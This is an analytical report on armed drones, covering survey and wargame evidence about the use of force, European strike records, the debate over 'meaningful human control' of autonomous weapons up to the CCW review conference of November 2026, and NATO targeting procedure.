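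The European survey also tested the reason for the effect. One group read an extra sentence saying that the drone strike would put none of their country's military personnel at risk. These readers rated deaths among their own forces as less likely than other readers of the drone story did, at an average of 3.46 out of seven compared with 3.99. Yet their support for the strike, at 4.06, was almost the same as that of the other readers. If drones were popular mainly because they save soldiers' lives, the extra sentence should have raised support more. A reminder that drone strikes often kill civilians lowered support by about twice as much as switching from paratroopers to drones raised it.

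Most of these experiments make the wrong comparison for a state deciding whether to arm its drones. The Netherlands, Germany and Belgium already had armed jets, so they could already attack from the air at little risk to their own side, at least against an enemy without air defences. For them, the relevant comparison is between public support for drone strikes and public support for jet strikes. Walsh and Schulzke did include crewed aircraft, and found that drones had only a small advantage over them. Public opinion is therefore weak evidence that arming a drone removes an important restraint.

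### Officers and presidents

The people who plan and order attacks may respond to risk differently from the public. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), by a former Air Force officer who is now a political scientist at MIT, reports an experiment that presented the same crisis to 78 officers at two U.S. Air Force colleges and 303 members of the American public. In the scenario, a hostile state has begun to develop chemical weapons, and the United States plans to destroy the factory. Every participant read that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate chance of success; only the type of force varied.

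| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Members of the public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Special operations troops | 8% | 61% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | 63% | 57% |

The type of force made a large difference to the officers and no significant difference to the public. This fits poorly with the usual argument that a public afraid of casualties holds back its leaders. Here the officers were the cautious ones, and they were much less cautious about using a drone. One major wrote that sending one would risk no loss of life, at least until the enemy responded.

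The officers' results are suggestive but imprecise. Each group had only 25 to 27 members, and the margins of error for the drone and the bomber overlap. More than a third of the officers in the drone group still refused to launch, some because they doubted a drone could destroy the factory or feared that a failed attack would provoke the use of the weapons. In a real crisis, the officers would not make such a decision alone, although people like them draw up the options from which ministers and presidents choose.

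American strike totals are weaker evidence than they first appear that drones make leaders readier to use force. Unmanned air strikes rose from around 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?*, though these figures probably leave out the main battlefields in Afghanistan and Iraq. The article draws on *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, in which Macdonald and Schneider (2017) used the verbs in the two presidents' statements to estimate how willing each was to take risks. They found that Obama, the more cautious of the two, relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to send crewed aircraft. This finding better explains which aircraft each president chose than whether he chose to strike. Bush also had far fewer armed drones for most of his presidency.

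There is better evidence that domestic politics affects the choice of weapon. Chávez and Gannon (2023), in *Fighting in the War Room*, examined American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings used higher-technology force. They argue that an unpopular president wants fewer casualties and closer control, and can order a single drone or missile strike far more easily than direct how troops enter a city. Because their statistics adjust for each operation's military campaign, the result concerns how an unpopular president fights a conflict already under way. It does not show that the president would have stayed out without drones.

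Drones may also affect officials' judgement for reasons that have little to do with votes. CNAS (2018) suggested that drones' attractive qualities, such as precision and distance, may sometimes be too reassuring. It added that Obama's officials often believed their own painstaking attention made up for the flaws in their policy. The next administration inherited the aircraft and the policies but had little of their experience.

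Low risk also makes a leader's threats less convincing, because the side making them has less to lose. Lin-Greenberg ran a wargame in which players could send either a B-2 bomber or an unmanned aircraft with similar characteristics. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), some picked the bomber because risking a crew showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. A government may therefore prefer a crewed aircraft when it wants to frighten an opponent, but it has no such reason when it only wants to destroy a target.

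### Whether a drone strike replaces another attack

Governments could already strike without endangering a pilot before anyone armed the Predator. In August 1998 President Clinton responded to the bombing of two American embassies by firing cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan. Several officers in Lin-Greenberg's experiment also thought of cruise missiles, and one who rejected the crewed bomber suggested a drone or a cruise missile instead. An armed drone can observe for hours and strike much faster than a cruise missile can, but it is no safer for the attacker.

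The clearest examples of drones leading a state to do something new involve reconnaissance. In June 2017 Pakistani jets shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistan, one of several that had crossed the border that year. Lin-Greenberg notes that Iran had rarely entered Pakistan's airspace before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft able to do so. The case supports the view that governments take chances with drones that they would not take with pilots. It is little evidence about the effect of arming drones, though, because an unarmed drone can make the same flight.

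Lin-Greenberg has since extended the argument with case studies and archival research. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, published in November 2025, he says that drones are widening the range of situations in which leaders will use military force, especially crises short of war. He calls the danger a "moral hazard" because leaders may take an action more often if they think it carries little risk. Schleusener, writing for the Center for International Policy, adopts his phrase "menu of options" for the actions that drones make available between doing nothing and major escalation, including limited strikes.

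None of these studies counts how many drone strikes would have gone ahead with another weapon. This would be difficult to count because governments seldom publish the attacks they considered and rejected. The effect is probably largest where a government has found a target, has no troops nearby and faces no serious air defences. A raid would then be dangerous and a jet might arrive too late, so the realistic alternative to a drone strike is often no strike. CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds* reports a similar view from Matthew Fuhrmann and his co-authors, who expected drones to lower the barriers to force inside a state's own territory or in undefended airspace.

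The Dutch ministry's main reason for arming the Reaper is that a target can move before another weapon arrives. If the ministry is right, an armed Reaper will sometimes attack people whom Dutch forces would otherwise have lost, and the number of strikes will rise, which supports the argument that armed drones make force easier to use. Supporters count these extra strikes as a benefit because some of them would protect troops under fire. Walsh and Schulzke also suggest that drones could make it easier to intervene against mass killings. More frequent use of force is a drawback only if the additional strikes are, on the whole, ones that a government should not have made.

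### When someone shoots down the drone

Drones may also affect what happens after the first use of force. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and announced sanctions.

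Many things besides the missing pilot could explain the difference between two real incidents, so Lin-Greenberg (2022) used a controlled wargame in *Wargame of Drones* to compare the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had half an hour to recommend a response after a fictional state shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

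All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft proposed military strikes, but none of the teams that lost the drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost the crewed aircraft spoke more angrily, and two planned to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the crewed version of the game involved four deaths as well as the loss of an aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers, varying whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines these results with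 historical cases and concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX had made a similar argument in a 2018 study. ExecutiveGov reports that Foeke Postma and Wim Zwijnenburg found drones lower the threshold for force on both sides, in their view, because owners are more willing to send them and opponents are more willing to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg agrees that drones have this effect on both sides and cites another of his wargames as support. But while PAX warned of a greater risk of international conflict, the teams in his main wargame kept the loss of a drone from leading to one.

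His finding does not easily apply to armed drones. The lost aircraft in the game had no weapons, and the players were on the side that lost it. A state whose people die in a drone strike has no obvious reason to react more mildly because the attacker's pilot was safe. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

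### Strike records after arming

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that armed drones would rarely win wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down. They expected governments to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* disputes the first conclusion, citing the dominant role of armed drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and argues that cheap drones make conflict tempting. The later wars show that Horowitz and his colleagues underestimated drones on the battlefield, but they don't show whether the wars would have started without drones.

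Many states that arm their drones go on to use them. Alparone and colleagues report that 15 countries had joined the United States, Israel and Britain as owners of armed drones by 2016, and that more than half of the 15 had carried out strikes. Before getting armed drones, some of the best-known users were already fighting the groups they later struck. Examples are Turkey's attacks on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State, all listed in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020).

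In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, the same three researchers, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, studied the 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. They found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. Their main method compares changes within each country after allowing for trends that all the countries shared. It cannot fully rule out that governments bought drones when terrorism was at its worst and likely to fall anyway. The study measures terrorist attacks, so it leaves open whether the governments used force more often.

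European cases allow a closer look, because three states with similar armed forces have very different records.

| | France | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | First strike in December 2019 | In use since 2008 | Missiles approved in April 2022 |
| Fighting at the time | Already at war in the Sahel | Already at war in Afghanistan | Had left Afghanistan; left Mali in 2023 |
| Known strikes | Yes, in the Sahel | Hundreds in Iraq and Syria alone | None |

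French Reapers began to strike almost as soon as they were armed, and one strike in Mali killed Adnan Abu Walid al-Sahrawi, the leader of the Islamic State group in the region. But French jets and helicopters had been attacking armed groups there for years, and they continued after the Reapers had missiles. In a January 2021 attack, for example, a drone crew watched while jets dropped the bombs. Some of the drone strikes must have replaced attacks by these other aircraft, but the record does not show how many. When France withdrew from Mali in 2022 and from Niger in 2023, it still had its armed drones but no longer had a campaign there.

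Britain's record is longer but just as hard to interpret. Over Iraq and Syria, its Reapers struck on a much smaller share of their missions than its jets did. That does not suggest that Reaper crews were eager to fire, although they also flew many missions only for surveillance. A strike in Syria in August 2015 fits the critics' argument much better. A British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, more than three months before the House of Commons voted for air strikes there. The government said it was acting in self-defence. British jets were already bombing Iraq and could perhaps have reached him, so the drone may have made the strike easier without being essential to it.

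No strike by a German drone has become public in the more than four years since the vote on missiles. That makes Germany the obvious counterexample, but it has had little occasion to strike. By the time its crews could have finished training with the missiles, German troops had left Afghanistan and were leaving or had left Mali. The coalition's conditions on combat use may also have restrained later governments, but nobody can tell until Germany sends an armed Heron TP on a dangerous mission.

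These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the weapon from the reasons for acquiring it. A government that expects to fight has more reason to arm its drones, and would probably carry out more strikes than its neighbours even if the drones stayed unarmed. One therefore cannot conclude from France and Britain that armed drones cause strikes, or from Germany that strict rules prevent them.

A stronger test would compare governments that wanted armed drones but could not get them with similar governments that could. Suitable pairs may exist because the United States refused some exports while China was willing to sell. Researchers would have to count attacks by jets, helicopters and ground troops as well as by drones to see whether the total rose.

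## What meaningful human control requires

Governments that armed their drones promised that people would stay in charge of them. The Dutch state secretary told parliament that qualified people would decide on every shot, and the French defence minister promised that her country's drones would not become "killer robots". These promises do not specify what a person must know and be able to do before a strike counts as that person's decision. Campaigners and diplomats mostly discuss this question as one of "meaningful human control".

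The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. In early 2013 British ministers assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that April, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, that the government needed to explain what counted as control, and asked it to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a November 2013 memo for diplomats, the group set out some of what this control required. The people who plan and launch an attack would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.

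Article 36 chose "meaningful" deliberately. Richard Moyes, one of its founders, later defended the word as broad and general, whereas "appropriate" would tie the standard to the context of each case. The United States bases its own policy on "appropriate", and diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over such words in 2026.

### The soldier, the button and the light

A soldier sits in a closed room with a button and a light. Whenever the light comes on, the soldier presses the button, and a weapon somewhere else fires. The soldier doesn't know what switches the light on, what the weapon is or who is in front of it.

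This soldier is in the loop, since nothing fires until a person acts. But hardly anyone would call this meaningful control, and Article 36 ruled out a very similar case in its papers. The more detailed accounts of the standard differ on why the soldier's control is not meaningful.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave the most practical account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They started from the way armed forces already use weapons and picked out three elements:

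- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have sufficient information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

The soldier presses the button consciously but does not meet the requirement to be informed, because a light does not help anyone judge whether an attack is lawful. The testing and training could still be faultless, since the weapon may work exactly as its designers intended and the soldier can learn the job in a minute.

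On this account, people who use weapons need better information, but not necessarily a live view of the target. Horowitz and Scharre point out that people have fired weapons without such a view since the catapult. A captain who fires a missile over the horizon can meet their standard by having good reason to believe that the target is a warship and understanding well how the missile behaves.

The account is weaker on time, because the three elements set no minimum time for a decision. Suppose the soldier gets a sharp picture of the target but has only two seconds to look at it. The picture might be sufficient for a lawyer with hours to study it but useless to the soldier. The word "informed" has to cover this case.

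The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

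The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

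One can test for tracking by changing the morally relevant facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes, for example whether the weapon holds its fire if a school bus stops beside the tank. The soldier will press the button regardless, so any response has to come from whatever switches on the light. The soldier also fails the tracing condition, but a commander who understands the whole arrangement might satisfy it. On this account, the soldier exercises no control, but the system as a whole could still be under meaningful human control, with or without the soldier.

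That result is uncomfortable but probably right, since a person who adds neither knowledge nor judgement adds no control. Checking the tracking condition is a greater difficulty. An inspector can find out whether an operator had a camera and a minute to think, but nobody can easily establish that software would respond to every fact that should stop an attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on what the weapon may do. In 2021 it proposed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the call to allow autonomous attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military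 radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk of unlawful attack. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of them.

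Limits of this kind help a commander foresee what a weapon will do. Someone who sends a weapon to search a small patch of open sea for 20 minutes, and only for warships, can anticipate nearly everything it might hit. Nobody could do that for a weapon searching a city for a week. But the limits only reduce the damage a soldier can do by pressing the button uninformed, and don't give the soldier any more information. They might not apply in that case, because the ICRC wrote them for autonomous weapons, and a weapon that needs a person to press a button for every shot is arguably not autonomous.

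### Control, judgement and responsibility

People often use "control" to mean power over the machine, judgement about the target, or responsibility for the result. A person can have one of these without having all three, so the table lists them separately for five people.

| Person | Control over the machine | Judgement about the target | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with the button and the light | Full, since nothing fires without the press | None | Easy to assign, hard to justify |
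| Gun crew shelling a position that an observer has reported | Ends when the shell leaves the barrel | Mostly the observer's and the commander's | Shared with both |
| Officer supervising a Phalanx gun on a warship | Can switch it off, if there is time | Whether to switch it on, not which missile to shoot | For switching it on and leaving it on |
| Commander who launches a Harpy at enemy radars | Little or none after launch | The area and the kind of target | For the choice of area and moment |
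| Analyst who identifies a target on video | None | A large part | Shared, and often difficult to establish |

In 2018 the American delegation in Geneva objected to the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" on the grounds that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the system recommended. This is a good argument that control over the machine is not enough. It does not show that judgment is enough, since a commander may judge a target well at noon and be unable to stop the weapon when an ambulance arrives at one o'clock.

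Responsibility is the easiest of the three to supply on paper, because a government can name an officer who will answer for whatever the weapon does. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little real control over.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon did. The programmers could not predict its actions, the commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Lawyers can answer that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is at fault for launching it. That answer works well if the commander knew, or should have known, how the weapon might behave, so it depends on the information and testing that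 Horowitz and Scharre require before the attack.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but does not define "appropriate". American officials defended this flexibility in 2018, arguing that the right level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

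Beyond its best-known phrase, the directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request further instructions. Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

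The directive's rules on time and area resemble the ICRC's, except that the commander sets the limits for each mission and the directive sets no maximum. The soldier with the button would probably fail the American test as an individual. But the commander who deployed the weapon can provide the necessary judgement, so the arrangement as a whole might pass.

In June 2026 a committee of the US Senate tried to spell out the phrase in law. The Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It then lists what a weapon needs:

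- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or to end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

A bare light would not count as adequate monitoring data, so the soldier's weapon would fail because of its design, whatever the commander knew. The records would also help investigators trace a bad strike to a person. However, some existing weapons do not fit the list easily. An operator cannot take manual control of a loitering munition that flies beyond radio range, and lawyers would have to decide whether a self-destruct timer counts as a way to end an attack.

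The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its Republican majority accepted a draft that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, although the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

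After committee approval, the full Senate and the House of Representatives must still agree on a common text of the defence bill before any of this can become law, and provisions often change or disappear in the process. A statute would matter mainly because only Congress could change it, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time.

### The UN text

The wider attempt to define the standard takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts has met there since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to agree on the elements of an instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding.

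The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners could find "control" in this compromise and Americans could find "judgement", along with the tie to context that Moyes had wanted to avoid. Under the draft, states should make sure that:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
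- the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make alone
- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including by learning during the mission
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects

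This list is close to the ICRC's approach and much more useful to a weapons designer than the phrase above it. But the draft uses "should", so even there the measures were recommendations.

The definition of an autonomous weapon covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". This left a gap, because a soldier who presses a button for every shot is arguably intervening, in which case none of the rules apply.

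The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, closed part of this gap in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, he told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. On this reading, a weapon that could fire by itself is covered even if its owner has added a button. A weapon that cannot fire unless a soldier presses the button is not covered, even if the soldier knows very little.

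In den Bosch also stated that picking out a particular formation counts as choosing the targets, while naming a class of targets does not. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the definition and the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It also reported that in the last week, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also narrowed the relevant law from all international law to humanitarian law, which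 governs armed conflict but not policing.

The loss of the requirements on predictability and reliability is probably the most serious for human control. In August the ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. If commanders cannot predict how a weapon will behave, they cannot know what they are about to do, however much they know about the target. Commanders can still insist on predictable weapons, and the existing law on indiscriminate attacks gives them a reason to, but the agreed text no longer states the requirement explicitly.

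The order of the words also became an issue. The earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", but the final text has "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly describes the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

Turkey's delegate gave the United Nations meeting a much narrower reading, saying that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is reasonable, and Horowitz and Scharre would agree with it, but the first would mean that the phrase adds very little.

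### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. During the conference, the coalition Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Part of the apparent increase may come from the coalition's broader category, which includes states that are open to negotiations but have not necessarily asked for them.

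Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had argued that humans must always remain in control and that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Belgium was about to put missiles on its drones, but this did not necessarily conflict with its support for a treaty. Its parliament had asked for armed drones and for human responsibility in the same resolution, and a drone whose crew selects each target does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

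The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. It accepts human control as an important way of complying with the law but wants each state to choose its form and method, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules. At the September meeting, China supported further development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, which committed it to little. Britain also asked for a way forward with broad support.

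The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but did not authorise treaty negotiations. It postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding. Delegates finished after four in the morning. Farge reports that they spent hours of the last night on a few words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced delegates to cancel some formal meetings.

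Participants described the outcome very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

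The Swiss have a point, because the group's earlier task was to collect elements and its new one is to write an instrument. But the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can still block one in 2028, and nothing in the mandate makes that harder. Some observers and former officers told Reuters that governments should consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, and got strong treaties fairly quickly, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could define human control far more strictly than the September text, but it would probably not bind the countries that build most of the weapons.

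### Is the phrase any good?

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had won wide support largely because it was so imprecise that states with incompatible policies could all endorse it. She also warned that a loose new standard could erode the existing law of war unless states treated that law as a minimum.

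Defenders reply that the law of war is full of vague terms. It requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and soldiers apply both terms although neither has a numerical definition. Manuals, training and court cases have given these words a usable meaning over decades, and the same could happen to "meaningful".

That reply is fair if somebody has the authority to interpret the standard. It works less well if every state chooses its own form of control, as Russia wants, and keeps its weapons reviews secret, as most states do. The better remedy is to rely less on the adjective and more on numerical limits. A limit of 30 minutes, ten square kilometres and two attacks leaves much less to argue about than any of the words diplomats have proposed, though the numbers would have to vary by weapon.

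Another objection is that human control defeats the purpose of autonomy. Armed forces want autonomous weapons because these weapons react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and let a few operators use many weapons at once. If a person has to approve each shot, the force loses most of these advantages.

This is correct about approving each shot, but none of the main accounts requires that. Under all of them, a commander can exercise control before launch by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target. This gives less control the longer the weapon flies before it attacks. A Turkish Kargu can fly for 15 minutes, so the commander's information about the area is at most 15 minutes older at the attack than at launch. With an Israeli Harop it may be nine hours older, and a market may have opened beside the target by then. For longer flights, the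 commander needs to choose an emptier area or a narrower type of target, or to have a working link to the weapon.

Strict rules would still prohibit some uses of autonomy, as their supporters intend. The ICRC's proposal would forbid a weapon that hunts for individual soldiers even if an army found it very useful. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. They might, in some settings, but a government that believes this has good reason to accept strict requirements on testing and reliability. Russia instead helped weaken a text that had contained such requirements.

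A third group of critics would replace "control" with "command". Commanders state an aim, set limits, choose whom to send and answer for the result, but they have never controlled their soldiers' every movement. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes that commanders could authorise an autonomous weapon's actions in advance through a written "advance control directive". She models it on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The commander would think carefully beforehand, and the directive would apply when events moved too fast for deliberation.

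"Command" does describe military practice better in one important respect. The Dutch scholar Merel Ekelhof showed in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that many people share the decisions in an air force's targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, using coordinates from planners, may know little about the target firsthand. Anyone who judges control only by the last person in the chain could mistake this pilot for the soldier with the button. The pilot differs because other people have examined the target, and the pilot knows this and can ask questions or turn back.

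But the comparison with commanding soldiers fails when circumstances change after the order, which is when control matters most. A soldier with outdated orders can see that the enemy has surrendered, or that the building is now full of families, and hold fire. Soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. An autonomous weapon recognises only the changes its designers prepared it for. Its commander therefore has to foresee much more than an officer who sends out a patrol, or keep some means of stopping the weapon after launch.

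## Where people decide in a strike by a remotely piloted aircraft

The Dutch government holds that an armed Reaper always meets the standard of meaningful human control. In its May 2023 letter to parliament on arming the aircraft, the Ministerie van Defensie based this view on its promise that qualified people would decide on every shot and on the fact that the crew steers the aircraft continuously. The ministry added that using a weapon from a Reaper is technically no different from using one from a crewed attack aircraft.

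Both reasons are true, and they show that the Reaper is not an autonomous weapon. But they concern only control over the aircraft and the trigger, and the main accounts of the standard also require people to know enough about the target. The soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on also takes part in every shot. A Reaper crew is better placed than that soldier only if other people have found out the right things about the target, checked them and passed them on.

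### One strike, step by step

Suppose a Dutch Reaper joins a NATO operation, and analysts suspect that a house on the edge of a town holds rockets. NATO's doctrine divides the planning, execution and assessment of an attack into six phases. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) describes these phases, drawing on military documents, courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

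The operation starts with a political mandate. The North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat and a veto, decides to intervene and sets the objectives, the constraints and the broad kinds of target, such as air defences or military supplies. The Dutch government decides separately whether to take part. Ministers work from diplomatic, economic and military assessments, and none of them knows about the house. They can prevent the strike only by excluding that kind of target or by not sending the Dutch aircraft. Ekelhof notes that political guidance is often broad and vague, so officers have to settle many of the details later.

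The rules of engagement turn the mandate into orders about firing. Governments approve them on military and legal advice, and each state can add its own restrictions, called caveats. A Dutch caveat against attacking homes would rule out this strike. The rules also affect how sure a commander must be, so the same video could justify an attack under one set of rules but not under another. In Kabul in 2021, American forces fired in self-defence on "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, expected later strikes in Afghanistan to need a higher standard, according to a U.S. Central Command briefing transcript (2021).

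Intelligence staff then develop the target by working out what the house is for and how it fits into the enemy's supply system. They check that the information is correct and current, and ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. One part of the force, such as the air component, nominates the house for a joint list. A board of advisers, national representatives and officers from each component discusses the nomination, and the joint force commander approves it, rejects it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives. Anyone on the board can object, but the board mostly judges a file that other people have compiled. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work.

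Weeks may pass before a Reaper is overhead, so somebody has to confirm that the house still matches the file. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre and then leave, so that a week later local people have begun to return. A former operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that the sensor operator keeps the camera on the building and feeds the video to an analyst. In 2018, at least three people were needed to watch and report on one video feed. The crew, the analysts or the commander can hold the attack if the video does not match the file. Each knows only what the camera shows and what the others report.

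Planners choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm, partly with software. Using a smaller warhead or striking at a different hour can lower the estimate. The commander uses the estimate to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must call off the attack if it would be. The estimate depends heavily on how many people the analysts think are inside. If they have missed a family, it will be too low even if the calculation is careful.

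A legal adviser reviews the target, the estimate and the rules of engagement. The adviser can warn the commander that an attack would be unlawful but cannot forbid it, although a commander who ignored the warning would have to justify the attack afterwards. Lawyers usually rely on the same reports as everyone else, so they can apply the law correctly to mistaken facts about the target.

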